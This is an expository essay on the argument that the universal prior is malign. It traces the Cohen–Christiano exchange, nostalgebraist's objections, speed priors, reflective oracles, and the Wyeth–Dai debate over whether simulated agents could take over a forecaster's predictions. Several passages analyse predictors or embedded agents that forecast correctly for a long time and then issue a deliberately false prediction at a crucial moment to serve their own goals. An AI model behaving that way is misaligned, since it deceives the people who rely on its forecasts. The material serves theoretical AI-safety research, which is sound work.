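Cohen's Turing machine has an input tape, a write-only output tape, and several work tapes for its calculations. At each step, the machine uses its current state and the symbols it is reading to look up what to write on each tape, which way to move, and which state to enter next in a table of instructions. Random bits fill the input tape, so each machine gives a probability distribution over outputs. Cohen weights the machines by their number of states, giving equal weight to machines with the same number. The weighted mixture is a version of the universal prior.

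The agents and their universe are patterns on the work tapes. The output rule is a separate set of entries in the machine's table, and the machine never reads what it has written on the output tape. Agents who studied their physics perfectly would therefore learn the instructions for the work tapes but nothing about the output rule. Even if one work tape were an exact copy of the output tape, the agents living on it could not tell.

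Cohen also argued from symmetry. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, another machine with equal weight writes a 0 there and is otherwise identical. Both machines contain the same agents, so anything they do to produce a 1 in one machine produces a 0 in the other.

He also gave a numerical example. With one input tape, two work tapes, two symbols and ten states, a machine can be in 80 reading situations. In each one it might write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing to the output, which allows 3^80 output rules, or about 2^127. State 7 might affect most of what happens in the agents' universe and still never write an output bit. If all these rules are equally likely, the agents have about a one in 2^127 chance of guessing the right one, however intelligent they are.

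Cohen thought that the agents have one clue, which is the assumption that their machine has matched real data. They should therefore expect it to be among the simplest machines that could have done so. If the output came from an easily described corner of their universe, a much simpler machine could probably have printed the same string. Cohen concluded that the agents should expect the output to depend on complex features of their civilisation, which would be hard to change. But this follows only if the contents of the corner are simple too. If the agents copy a camera's recording into the corner, a simpler machine that doesn't contain the agents would not print it.

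### Why a wrong guess does little harm

Christiano accepted that the agents couldn't observe the output rule, and in his story they never receive any feedback about whether their efforts work. He denied that this puts them at a disadvantage compared with the intended generator, which also has a mirror image that prints every bit flipped. If this symmetry halves the agents' weight, it halves the intended generator's weight too, so the ratio between them stays the same.

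A wrong guess about the symbols also doesn't lead to the opposite prediction. Suppose the camera has recorded 0101 and the agents want the forecaster to expect a 1 next. They encode 01011 in photons, using one frequency for 0 and another for 1. A machine that reads the frequencies the other way round prints 10100. This differs from the camera's data from the first bit, so the data rule out the machine before it can predict a 0. Christiano agreed that the agents couldn't make outputs in general more likely to start with a 1. They only want to give more weight to outputs that start with the camera's data and continue with a 1.

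Cohen described the agents as trying to work out which machine they were in. Christiano preferred to say they live in infinitely many machines, which simulate the same universe but read it in different ways. The agents want some of these machines to print their string and don't need to know which ones. Cohen thought the two descriptions were equivalent but found his own easier to reason with.

Cohen also objected that sensible agents don't act on wild guesses. A gambler offered a certain 0.9 or a coin flip between 0 and 1 takes the 0.9. Cohen thought Christiano's story required agents who would guess at random how their output worked and then behave as if they had learned the answer. Christiano replied that choosing at random was only one of the available strategies, so agents who chose the best one would have at least as much influence.

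### What it takes to read a camera

None of the 3^80 output rules in Cohen's example would read a camera's data. A rule that did would need many more states to find the camera and decode its sensor. Christiano therefore compared all the ways to extend a physics-simulating machine so that it prints something. Nearly all print garbage, but a tiny share print the camera's data, and another tiny share print something a civilisation could control.

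He supposed, using arbitrary numbers, that 2^(-1000) of these extensions read a given camera and 2^(-600) read the highest-energy events in the universe. Agents who controlled those events would then have a 400-bit advantage, although any particular extension would almost certainly not read the events. On this view, the agents' low chance of reaching the output doesn't matter as long as the camera's chance is lower.

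Christiano illustrated the comparison with the Game of Life. In a Game of Life universe with a planet like Earth, a recording might be the magnetisation of part of a moving hard disk. To read it, a program would have to locate the disk, follow it through the grid, and recognise which patterns of cells count as magnetised. Agents who understood the rules could instead switch a single cell on and off at successive time steps. If the universe had started with a small patch of live cells on an empty grid, they could use a cell in that patch, because more programs would read it than would read a distant cell. Christiano acknowledged that the Game of Life was unlike our physics and an unnatural choice for a Turing machine.

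The agents could also prepare for many output rules at once. For example, they could write the same data in clumps of matter the size of stars, send it out to infinity at very high energy, or make it the most common pattern in some kind of record. They could ignore the great majority of rules, which nobody can influence. A quadrillion copies of the data would be worth about 50 bits if a program could reach each copy as easily as if it were the only one.

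Cohen conceded that he had been wrong to treat the agents as completely ignorant. They know that their output is probably simple relative to their universe. If they write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere, the output becomes more likely to contain it. He still thought their control would be very imprecise, because simple alterations of the string would become almost as likely as the string itself. But if an altered version no longer begins with the camera's data, the forecaster will already have discarded it, for the same reason as in the photon example.

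Christiano and Cohen still disagreed about what the best program would search for. Christiano believed that a pattern produced by agents would be much easier to specify than importance, but Cohen doubted this. He argued that a program searching for messages would have to choose which message took precedence, or combine several, and then turn physical signals into bits. He also thought that worlds with important predictions were likely to contain agents, so the two searches might need similar instructions. He eventually gave rough estimates in bits for each step.

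### Output that begins before the agents exist

The agents can't change anything that their machine printed before they evolved. Cohen expected most simple machines to start printing long before then. A machine that waited for the agents would need a cumbersome way of detecting that they had appeared.

Christiano answered that he was considering only machines that had not yet printed anything. The intended generator must also print nothing until someone has built the camera. Machines that start early also tend to be ruled out by their output. If a machine prints 1,000 random bits before life evolves, the chance that they match the camera's first 1,000 bits is 2^(-1000). Only programs that start late matter, and starting late makes them longer.

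The added length depends on how the program specifies the time. Suppose the camera begins recording 10^10 years after its universe starts, and the agents begin writing 10^13 years after theirs does. Specifying the agents' starting time to the same precision takes about ten more bits than specifying the camera's. If the agents begin after 10^100 years, it takes about 300 more. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth lists this added length among the obstacles to the argument and credits Abram Demski with noticing it. It implies that life in the agents' universe probably has to evolve fairly quickly.

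The agents may be able to avoid most of this description length by waiting for a time that is easy to describe. A typical step number with about 1,000 digits takes about 3,300 bits to write out, but "step 10^1000" is a short description. One commenter on nostalgebraist's essay imagined a civilisation that flies a rocket to the centre of its universe and leaves a plaque there for anyone who asks what the centre contains at that step.

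Christiano suggested that a program could also print only under conditions that never occur naturally, such as a collision at unprecedented energy, which the agents could then bring about. Wyeth warns that simple solutions to the timing problem may require a definition of intelligence. A program could use such a definition to find the forecaster directly, without simulating the agents' universe. A rule based on energy avoids this problem, provided that no natural event triggers it first.

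Christiano accepted that the camera comes earlier in history, in a universe where less is going on, so a program searching for something interesting would find it more easily, but he thought these effects were small. He tentatively concluded that the agents would have an overwhelming advantage if they devoted a larger share of their universe to sending messages than the forecaster's civilisation devoted to cameras, and did so for a much larger part of their history.

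### Searching for people who use an uncomputable prior

The difficulty nostalgebraist raises comes before the agents send any message. In accounts of the argument, agents search other universes for people using the universal prior. If those people compute the prior exactly, their universes must allow computations that no Turing machine can perform, so the agents cannot simulate those universes. If the universes are computable, the people in them must be using an approximation, and the argument's proponents would have to show that influencing the prior also influences the approximation.

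The agents affect the universal prior, because their universe is part of one of its programs. But they can't calculate the prior, so nostalgebraist doubts that they could work out which effects they want. They can study a computable approximation in detail, but he sees no reason to think that they could influence it.

One commenter replied that a single Turing machine can approximate the prior from below. nostalgebraist answered that this does little to help someone who has to act, because nobody can tell how close the approximation is.

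Christiano's version partly avoids this objection. His forecaster only reasons about the prior and may therefore live in a computable universe, so the agents could simulate its reasoning, even if that reasoning is inaccurate. They would then need the forecaster to reach roughly correct conclusions about what agents like them would do. Another commenter agreed with most of nostalgebraist's criticism but thought it showed that the scenario was underspecified. The outcome depends on how the forecaster accesses the prior and what kind of approximation is involved.

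According to nostalgebraist, practical approximations would also predictably differ from the prior by favoring fast programs. Nobody can wait forever, so any usable method ignores programs that take too long to print something, and a sensible designer would prefer fast programs even among those that finish in time. The agents' program may be short, but it is extremely slow because it has to simulate a whole universe, including countless galaxies irrelevant to the prediction, before it prints a bit.

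### Charging for running time

In *The Speed Prior* (2002), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber objected that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He proposed a prior that takes running time into account, postulating that the total probability of everything that cannot be computed within time t should be inversely proportional to t.

*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* defines the speed prior by running all programs in phases. In phase i, a program of length ℓ gets 2^(i-ℓ) steps, so each phase takes about twice as long as the previous one. The prior is

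S(x) = Σ 2^(-i) S_i(x), summed over the phases i = 1, 2, 3, …,

where S_i(x) is the total weight, 2^(-ℓ) for each program, of the programs that print x in phase i. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) explains the idea with a monkey at a keyboard, who must type a time limit before typing the program. If the program hasn't halted by then, its output doesn't count.

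A program of length ℓ that needs T steps first succeeds in phase ℓ + log T. Within a factor of two, it contributes

2^(-(2ℓ + log T)).

Length counts twice here because a longer program has a lower weight and gets fewer steps in each phase. It counts only once in Levin's related measure, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length.

Suppose a 200-bit program prints some data in 2^400 steps, and a 300-bit program prints the same data in 2^40 steps (about a trillion).

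| | Short, slow program | Long, fast program | Favoured program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in bits | 200 | 300 | |
| Steps | 2^400 | 2^40 | |
| Bits under the universal prior | 200 | 300 | Short, by 100 bits |
| Bits under Levin's measure | 600 | 340 | Fast, by 260 bits |
| Bits under the speed prior | 800 | 640 | Fast, by 160 bits |

The universal prior gives the short program 2^100 times the weight of the long one, whereas the speed prior gives the long program 2^160 times the weight of the short one.

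This supports nostalgebraist's claim that a practical method would give little weight to universes full of agents. But the intended generator also simulates a universe. If the agents' program takes a trillion times as long to run, the speed prior penalizes it by only about 40 bits more, so it could still get more weight if it is more than 40 bits shorter. The penalty mainly helps a third kind of program, which predicts the camera's data from patterns in it without simulating any universe. A forecaster who switched to the speed prior might therefore avoid the agents' influence only by giving up the true explanation too.

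The speed prior does not solve the practical problem either. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proves that its variant can predict data from any random process whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a power of the length of the data. But the variant itself cannot be computed in polynomial time and may take doubly exponential time, in which the exponent grows exponentially. A civilisation with enough resources could still compute it, so uncomputability no longer stops agents from simulating someone who uses such a prior.

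#### A fixed time limit

A simpler approach is to exclude slow programs. In the discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one commenter proposed giving equal weight to all programs of N bits that run for at most T steps. Short programs still have an advantage, because if a program uses only ℓ of its N bits, the rest can take any value, and every such variant counts towards its weight. The commenter said that a limited form of the usual guarantee still holds. If some program within the limits predicts the data well and has a complexity of K bits, the method will make at most about K bits' worth of errors more than that program does.

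Another commenter answered that a time limit would usually exclude our own universe, because it is extremely wasteful as a computation. The method would then have to find an efficient program that predicts well for other reasons. That program might be a general learning algorithm with goals of its own, and it could predict correctly until a false prediction served those goals. The first commenter appealed to the limit on total error, but that limit doesn't determine when the errors occur. If the limit is 200 bits, a prediction that gives the true outcome a probability of one in a thousand uses up only about ten of them, even if a war depends on the prediction.

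Evolved agents can also matter only if the limit on computation is high enough. Another commenter on nostalgebraist's essay pointed out that no computer we could build would run such a universe long enough to print anything, so these programs would contribute exactly zero to our approximations. They would affect only a forecaster in a universe with vastly more computing power than ours.

### A universe that simulates itself

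Suppose the agents find a forecaster whose method includes their universe among its programs. To see what the forecaster will predict, they have to simulate the forecaster's universe, which contains a computer that simulates theirs. That copy contains another simulation of the forecaster, and so on.

Every level slows the calculation, since each universe contains much besides the computer that matters. If the copy of the agents' universe runs a million times slower than the original, then after ten billion years the agents will have watched only the first ten thousand years of their copy's history. nostalgebraist concludes that by the time they see the forecaster read a bit from their universe, the reading will be in their own distant past, where they can no longer change it.

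He considered whether the agents could achieve more by reasoning than by simulation. They might guess that the forecaster will read again from a place it has read before. But to choose the best message, they would have to forecast events in another civilisation over an extremely long period. He thought the whole argument depends on a gap between the power needed to use a prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to influence it, and that nobody had shown this gap exists.

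Commenters replied that gaps of this kind are common. One imagined a government that consults ten experts. An expert can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, and try to exploit this, without building copies of the government and the other nine experts. Someone else objected that the other nine can do the same, so no expert can predict the outcome without thinking about all the others. The first commenter answered that this made it an ordinary game, which some people play better than others.

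Another commenter compared the problem to a geometry puzzle in which several people must find the volume of a pyramid, each from different measurements. A good geometer who knows which measurements the others have can work out who will succeed, and how closely the rest can estimate the volume, without simulating anyone's thoughts. Similarly, agents might work out what most civilisations would do from the circumstances they all face. The comparison works only if everyone reasons well, because mistakes depend on the details of particular minds. The commenter acknowledged that the comparison was speculative and knew of no proof that the agents' problem was similar.

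#### Whether small errors stay small

The replies assume that agents who understand the prior approximately would behave almost like agents who understand it exactly. nostalgebraist questioned this with an example from fluid mechanics. Engineers can often ignore a small term in an equation and get a nearly correct answer. But if they ignore the friction in air flowing over a wing, they miss the boundary layer, a thin region next to the surface that greatly affects the forces on the wing, however small the friction is.

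He suspected that self-reference makes the universal prior a case of the same kind. If the agents had the exact prior, the prior inside their simulation would match the one outside, and the analysis could stop after one level. If they have only an approximation, the agents they simulate may have a coarser one, and so on at each level. The analysis would then have to establish whether this series converges, which nostalgebraist did not know.

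One commenter offered chess programs as evidence that it often does. To choose a move, a program has to account for what its opponent will do, which depends on what the opponent expects the program to do. Some programs deal with this by treating moves far ahead as random, and they still play well. The commenter accepted that this proves nothing about the prior, but thought it made exact self-reference a reasonable starting point.

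### Reflective oracles

A more formal reply gives every machine access to an oracle, a device that answers questions about what other machines will do. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) defines one that takes a machine and a number p, and answers whether the machine prints a 1 with probability greater than p. The machines can flip coins and query the same oracle, so a machine can query it about its own behaviour.

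An ordinary oracle could not answer every question of this kind. Suppose machine T queries the oracle on whether T is more likely to print a 1 than a 0, then prints whichever bit the oracle reports as less likely. Either answer would be false. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives this example and shows that a reflective oracle must answer T's query at random, with probability one half for each reply.

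To see why, let a be the probability that the oracle answers yes. T prints a 1 whenever the answer is no, so it prints a 1 with probability 1 - a. If 1 - a were greater than one half, the oracle would always have to answer yes, so a would be 1 and 1 - a would be 0. If 1 - a were less than one half, the oracle would always have to answer no, so 1 - a would be 1. The only consistent value is one half, where the oracle may answer either way. *Reflective Oracles* proves that some oracle can answer every such question consistently.

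A reflective oracle would let agents reason about someone who uses a prior that contains their own universe, without an endless series of simulations. Christiano had worked on these oracles, and one commenter took this as a sign that he knew about the problem of self-reference.

#### A prediction with no message in it

Another commenter doubted that agents could send a message this way. A civilisation that can see a prediction of its own behaviour can do the opposite and make the prediction wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by making the prediction random, as it does for machine T, so the commenter suspected that the message would come out as essentially random bits.

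This happens to T because T always contradicts the oracle. A machine that prints a 1 regardless of the oracle's answer gets a prediction of 1. Agents who want the forecaster to expect a 1 have no reason to contradict that prediction, so they may resemble this machine more than T. The commenter replied that such agents would be ignoring the oracle, even though they needed it to find out what to print.

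Agents also can't choose the oracle's prediction by deciding to follow it. If a machine prints a 1 when the oracle gives 1 the higher probability and a 0 otherwise, then "always 1", "always 0" and "half and half" are all consistent predictions, and the definition doesn't determine which one the oracle will use.

The defender of the oracles replied that a consistent prediction can still carry a lot of information. If 2^100 actions are possible and only two are consistent, learning which two narrows the choice by 99 bits. The critic accepted that an oracle can narrow down actions that depend on its answers, as an equilibrium in game theory does, but thought that nobody could settle the question without a proper mathematical model of the agents and the forecaster.

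#### Predictors that belong to the world they predict

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) provides part of such a model and explains why ordinary oracles do not help. The best predictor for a class of computable hypotheses is harder to compute than the hypotheses. Giving every hypothesis an ordinary oracle for this predictor's forecasts makes the class more powerful, so its best predictor is again beyond what its hypotheses can compute. nostalgebraist had made a similar point, that a prior over machines with access to the universal prior would no longer be the universal prior. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor belongs to the same class as the hypotheses it uses.

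Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use reflective oracles to describe agents that predict both their own actions and what they observe. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that includes the agent and possibly others like it. The agents' predictions of one another are consistent because the set of hypotheses includes the universe they jointly produce. The paper also proves that such a prior links an agent's behaviour to that of its surroundings, since a universe of similar agents has a shorter description than one of dissimilar agents. An agent can therefore learn something about how others reason from its own reasoning. The framework is mainly about cooperation, and the results do not show that one agent could manipulate another's predictions from a different universe.

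These predictors still need an oracle that no computable universe contains. However, some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means an algorithm can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though nobody can tell when they have settled. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers this a real advantage for a reflective version of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent that chooses its actions with the universal prior, because the agent can keep improving its answers for as long as it runs. It also calls the need for unlimited computation a serious limitation. Agents in a computable universe could work with successive approximations to the oracle, which again raises nostalgebraist's question of whether approximate knowledge is good enough.

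Kusum proves a result that bears on what a hypothesis could do if it had the predictor's forecasts. Let ξ be the best predictor and let ν be a hypothesis that can be computed from ξ's forecasts with a program of k bits. Then for every string x,

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(-(k + C)) ν(x),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on ν. A hypothesis can therefore copy the predictor's own forecasts and change only some of them, and its description needs only enough bits to specify the changes. Kusum uses such hypotheses to show that the predictor can learn partial patterns, such as "every even bit repeats the bit before it", when nothing is known about the odd bits.

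The same construction allows a hypothesis that agrees with the predictor until one crucial moment and then gives a false forecast. If specifying the moment and the change takes 60 bits, the hypothesis starts with a share of about 2^(-60), ignoring C. Its forecasts match the predictor's exactly up to that moment, so the data cannot have increased its share, and its false forecast has almost no effect. To gain influence, a hypothesis must first predict the data better than the mixture does. Christiano's agents would have to do this by working out what the camera will record and which forecaster is using it, and Kusum's inequality does not determine how many bits that would take.

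## Comparing the rival descriptions bit by bit

Near the end of his exchange with Christiano, Cohen estimated how many bits a program with simulated agents would need and compared it with a direct program, which does the same job without them. The direct program is a third way to produce the camera's data, besides the intended generator and the program with agents. It has explicit instructions to run many possible worlds, look in each for people basing an important decision on the universal prior, and print the data those people are predicting.

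Cohen proposed the direct program in reply to a claim in Christiano's 2016 essay. Christiano wrote that, among programs that do anything interesting, those with agents plausibly have more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight, which corresponds to about 20 to 30 bits. Any competitor would have to be about as short and also make the anthropic update. Cohen answered that a program can make the update without life having to evolve first.

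The universal prior makes the anthropic update only if some program supplies it. According to *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, neural networks large enough to simulate the Game of Life have the same problem.

It matters to the forecaster whether agents or a direct program supply the anthropic update, because a direct program has no goals that could lead it to print correct bits for years and then a false one. It copies what people in the simulated worlds go on to observe. If direct programs have most of the weight, the forecaster can benefit from the update without giving agents control of the prediction.

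### The camera's place among important strings

Neither the agents nor the direct program can print only the camera's data, because many other strings are important too. Cohen pointed out that both programs need the same extra bits to pick out the camera's string, so these bits cancel in the comparison.

Let g be the length of the intended generator, and let s be the number of bits saved by restricting attention to important strings. The camera's string then takes g - s bits to specify within the restricted set. If a is the number of bits needed for agents who output the restricted set, and d is the length of a direct program that does so, the three totals are

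- g for the intended generator,
- a + g - s for the agents,
- d + g - s for the direct program.

The difference in length between the last two descriptions is a - d, so comparing them doesn't require knowing how long the camera's description is or how rare important strings are. The comparison depends only on whether "the universal prior restricted to important strings" has a shorter description as an explicit instruction or as something that civilisations sometimes output.

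The terms cancel exactly only if both programs give the camera the same share. Agents weight strings by what they stand to gain, while Cohen's direct program weights them by the universal prior. If the camera's share were 2^-20 in the agents' mixture and 2^-27 in the direct program's, the terms would leave the agents a seven-bit advantage.

Cohen considered whether agents in a world like ours might do better by using what they know about it to restrict their mixture to forecasters in similar worlds. But the program would then have to specify agents who live in a world like ours, and he argued that this takes as many bits as the narrower mixture saves.

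Christiano also argued, and Cohen accepted, that if the agents' program is shorter than the direct one, they control every important prediction, because they can copy the whole set of important strings. If the direct program is shorter, they might still take over some predictions, but only a tiny fraction unless the two lengths are very close.

### Cohen's estimates

Cohen divided the agents' program into five steps and gave a point estimate and a range for each.

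| Step | Point estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10 to 50 |
| The program has not yet printed anything | 18 | 10 to 30 |
| The agents make good guesses about which output they control | 40 | 18 to 150 |
| They decide to output the anthropically updated prior | 15 | 8 to 35 |
| They decide to deviate later | 5 | 1 to 12 |
| **All five steps** | **96** | |
| **Direct program** | **30** | 18 to 100 |

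The five steps add up to 96 bits, 66 more than the direct program. That gap would give the direct program about 7 × 10^19 times the weight of the agents.

Christiano asked whether the third step meant the simplest output that an advanced civilisation could control with modest resources. Cohen replied that the output had to be successfully controlled. He might have estimated one to five bits if it only had to be controllable. The rest of his estimate was for picking out agents that happened to guess the output rule correctly. But thinking about the step in Christiano's terms led him to lower his estimate to 25 bits, with a range of 15 to 60. That brings the agents' total to 81 bits and the gap to 51 bits, a factor of about two quadrillion.

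These figures are one person's guesses. Each range is a 50% interval for what Cohen's point estimate would become if he thought about the question alone for an hour and had to write down his reasoning, not for the true length. He also didn't know how many bits it takes to get past trivial programs, such as those that print an endless run of 0s, and said to add the same unknown number to the agents' first step and to the direct program.

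Cohen described the ranges as fairly correlated, so the estimates are likely to be too high or too low together. With the revised third step, the agents' steps total 44 bits at the lower ends of the ranges, against 18 for the direct program, and 187 bits at the upper ends, against 100. The direct program is shorter in both cases. The agents' description is shorter only if their steps are near the lower ends while the direct program is near its upper end, for example at 44 bits against 100.

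The table adds the intended generator to show what else depends on the estimates. It uses the revised total of 81 bits for the agents and gives each program's length relative to g.

| Bits saved by restricting to important strings | Intended generator | Agents | Direct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | g | g + 61 | g + 10 |
| 50 | g | g + 31 | g - 20 |
| 120 | g | g - 39 | g - 90 |

The direct program is 51 bits shorter than the agents' description in every row. If important strings are common, the intended generator is the shortest of the three. With a saving of 120 bits, the agents outweigh the intended generator, as Christiano claimed, but the direct program outweighs both. Someone who compares the agents only with the intended generator would therefore wrongly conclude that the agents control the prediction.

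#### The agents' decisions

Christiano objected to the last two steps, which together come to 20 bits. That would mean only about one civilisation in a million tries to influence the prior and then deviates. He found this surprisingly low, though not totally indefensible, since it depends on how many resources the attempt takes. He also saw no reason to count the two decisions separately, because a civilisation that wanted to influence forecasters would make both.

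Cohen separated them because some agents might copy the data only to keep their simulation running. His five bits mean that 31 of 32 civilisations that try to influence their output do so to survive, and only the remaining one ever makes a false prediction.

No answer to this dispute about motives would close the gap by itself. If one civilisation in a thousand made both decisions, the 20 bits would fall to 10 and the agents' total to 71. Even if every civilisation made both, the first three steps would still need 61 bits, 31 more than the direct program.

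The agents could also concentrate on forecasters whose machine favours them, but that would not quite close the gap either. Xu guessed that this advantage was worth 20 to 30 bits, which would reduce the revised gap to between 21 and 31 bits. Cohen told Christiano that he had been assuming, for the sake of argument, that the agents are given the right prior over worlds. He thought that one could build a direct program on that prior without much complication.

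#### Whether a machine can easily describe itself

Christiano had discussed a direct program in his original essay and rejected it. He thought describing the universal prior within itself would take far more bits than describing a universe with agents, because a direct program has to simulate other programs and so needs an interpreter. He argued that even simple interpreters are much longer than the simplest universes one can write in the same language.

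Cohen agreed that the interpreter adds length but thought the agents needed one just as much, because they can calculate what other programs do only in a universe whose physics supports general computation. He expected universes that organise themselves into simple computations to be at least as common as those that organise themselves into simple life. If so, a short program could find an interpreter already running in a simulated universe, just as Christiano's program finds agents.

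The reply makes the two cases more alike but doesn't show that they are equal. Once intelligent agents exist, they can design whatever interpreter they need, so the program doesn't have to specify it. But a direct program that relies on a naturally occurring interpreter has to find that interpreter and give it the right input. Cohen acknowledged that Christiano had thought a great deal about this point and that intuitions could reasonably differ.

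### A program that looks for messages

Christiano mainly objected that the table compared the wrong programs. Cohen's direct program searches many worlds for important predictions, while the agents' program simulates one universe and depends on the agents' guesses about how the program will read their output. A fairer rival would also search many worlds, but for a pattern that agents could make to influence the prior. The pattern might be the most common sequence or the record of the highest-energy experiments.

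This program replaces the first three steps in Cohen's table. It doesn't need a separate description of a universe where agents emerge or of the time when they begin to write, because it skips any world without the pattern. The agents also don't have to guess the output rule as precisely, since the program searches for something they have a reason to make. Christiano thought the fourth step would also largely disappear. If the pattern hardly ever occurs unless someone makes it deliberately, finding it already selects civilisations that decided to send a message.

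He believed that any search for important predictions would have an obviously simpler counterpart that a sophisticated civilisation could exploit.

Cohen accepted that the change would save a significant number of bits. In his view, a program is usually shorter when it is written to pick out a feature that would otherwise have to arise by chance. But he wanted the program to look for patterns that agents seem to have made, not patterns they could have made. A program that printed the most frequent sequence in an arbitrary world would probably not print a message. He thought recognising an apparent message was about as hard as recognising an important prediction. His very preliminary view was that the programs for the two searches have lengths within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

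That concession greatly changes the comparison. The next table keeps Cohen's 30 bits for the direct program and his five bits for the decision to deviate, and it uses the larger difference of 15 bits. It shows the result if the fourth step takes no bits and if it takes the full 15.

| Length of the search for messages | Agents' total without the fourth step | Agents' total with the fourth step |
|---|---|---|
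| 15 bits | 20 (agents ahead by 10) | 35 (direct program ahead by 5) |
| 30 bits | 35 (direct program ahead by 5) | 50 (direct program ahead by 20) |
| 45 bits | 50 (direct program ahead by 20) | 65 (direct program ahead by 35) |

The 51-bit gap now ranges from 35 bits in favour of the direct program to ten bits in favour of the agents. If the direct program is ahead by five bits, the agents have about 3% of the combined weight. If the agents are ahead by ten, they have 99.9%. So if one accepts Christiano's kind of search, Cohen's own figures no longer determine which program has more weight, although most of the cases in the table still favour the direct program.

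Christiano called the question a "blow-out" in the agents' favour and said he was mainly unsure whether any civilisation would be motivated to try. Neither of them even outlined a search program for importance or for messages, so their disagreement rests on how hard each property seems to define.

The direct program may also be open to manipulation by agents. A search for people who use the universal prior could find simulated people, whom agents have placed in a copy of our world with a different future. The direct program would then print some of the agents' false continuations along with the true one. The weight of the false continuations depends on whether the copies are easier to describe than the original.

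### Another universe's laws against a pointer to our planet

Wei Dai and Cole Wyeth discussed that comparison in 2025. Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo whom Hutter advises, used the name Predictoria for a universe in which someone predicts with the universal prior, and Adversaria for a simple universe whose inhabitants want to influence that person. In January, in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, he objected that someone in Predictoria can already explain the data by the laws of physics, so adding simulators in Adversaria seemed to make the explanation longer without explaining anything more.

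Dai replied with a case in which the simulators add almost nothing. In it, both universes have the same laws, and neither has random events or branches. Adversaria's inhabitants have colonised their universe and can run a trillion simulations of Predictoria at once. To keep the example simple, each simulation is a full-scale physical reconstruction with hidden nanobots that can change crucial events.

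In the notation used earlier for laws, starting conditions and pointers, the real explanation has a length of

K(L) + K(S | L) + K(P | L, S).

With S′ for Adversaria's starting conditions and P′ for the pointer to one simulation, the simulated explanation has a length of

K(L) + K(S′ | L) + K(P′ | L, S′).

Both descriptions include the same physical laws, so the laws don't affect the comparison. The program doesn't have to describe the simulation technology, the nanobots or the simulators' plan, because they all develop from S′ under those laws. If the starting conditions and pointers are about equally long, each simulation has about as much weight as the real planet, and a trillion simulations together have far more.

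Dai added the condition that civilisations like Adversaria's must not have much less total weight than civilisations like Predictoria's, so it must be fairly common for one kind to develop into the other. He thought the number of simulations would more than make up for the civilisations that did not develop this way. If one civilisation in a thousand ran such simulations, this would reduce the weight by ten bits, whereas a trillion equally accessible copies would increase it by 40.

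That 40-bit gain requires a pointer that picks places at random. If the program instead finds the simulators' computer and numbers the simulations, the first simulation's pointer is much shorter than most of the others. With the simple code for integers described earlier, the first simulation alone would have at least half the combined weight, however many others there were. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* similarly objected that running a trillion simulations certainly doesn't multiply a civilisation's weight by a trillion.

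Another commenter asked whether the simulators might live in Predictoria's own future. They could then reuse records of the data the forecaster used instead of reconstructing the forecaster's history. The two explanations would also share their starting conditions, so only the pointers would differ. The simulators' pointer would have to specify a later time, which might take more bits, but they could put their copy wherever it was easiest to find.

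#### How much of the pointer is free

Wyeth's April essay considers the case in which Adversaria's laws differ from Predictoria's. The simulated explanation then has to specify Adversaria's laws and a pointer to a simulation with Predictoria's laws. He reduces the comparison, more or less, to whether Adversaria's laws take more bits to specify than a pointer to our particular planet and the forecaster on it.

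At first he thought this obviously favoured the real explanation, because the simulators also have to specify the planet. He changed his mind when he considered whom they would want to influence. A program that picks a place in our universe without any criterion might read data from a dust cloud or the inside of a star. The simulators are interested only in decision-makers, which gives them "most of" the pointer without extra bits. Wyeth adds that the real explanation also needs further bits to specify a sensor attached to a robot or a brain.

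Hutter's method took 78 bits to locate Earth, of which 75 selected the Sun among the stars. If one planet in a billion has inhabitants who make predictions, restricting the choice to those planets saves 30 bits and leaves 48 to select Earth. Adversaria's laws would take about 32 bits if a four-state Turing machine is enough, slightly more than the restriction saves. The simulators would save most of the 78 bits only if fewer than about one planet in 550 billion were inhabited. The saving is larger if the pointer would otherwise have to exclude stars, dust clouds and the many sensors on Earth that nobody uses for decisions. But if the simulators' laws took the 16,000 bits that Hutter thought might be enough for known physics, they would far outweigh any saving of this kind.

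Wyeth also argues that the simulators' advantage cannot be very large. Intelligent life fills Adversaria, so once a program contains Adversaria's laws, it should need few more bits to define intelligence. A program for the real explanation could borrow that definition. For instance, it could simulate Adversaria, take whatever controls most of it as an example of intelligence, and use the example to find decision-makers in our universe. If borrowing the definition takes 20 bits, the real explanation is at most about 20 bits longer than the simulated one.

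Such a program is a version of Cohen's direct program that gets its definition from a simulated civilisation instead of spelling it out. The limit is useful because it holds whatever Adversaria's laws are. But Wyeth says only that the definition should take few bits, and even 20 bits would allow the simulators about a million times the weight of the real explanation.

#### The demands on both universes

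The simulated explanation must also specify when the simulators intervene. Wyeth lists several conditions that the two universes must meet.

| Universe | Demand | Reason or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaria | Its laws must be simple to compute | Longer laws reduce its weight |
| Adversaria | Intelligent life must evolve there | If the program had to define intelligence explicitly, it could find the forecaster directly |
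| Adversaria | Life must probably evolve fairly quickly | A pointer to a very late time may be long |
| Adversaria | Its inhabitants must care a great deal about universes they can't physically reach | Wyeth suspects that this would be a philosophical mistake |
| Adversaria | They must have a lot of computing power | They have to run the simulations |
| Adversaria | They may have to coordinate with others like them | Civilisations in computable universes may find it hard to reason about one another |
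| Predictoria | It must be computable and preferably simple | Otherwise the simulators need far more simulations to include it |
| Predictoria | Its inhabitants must be able to reason about Adversaria | They can probably do so only approximately |

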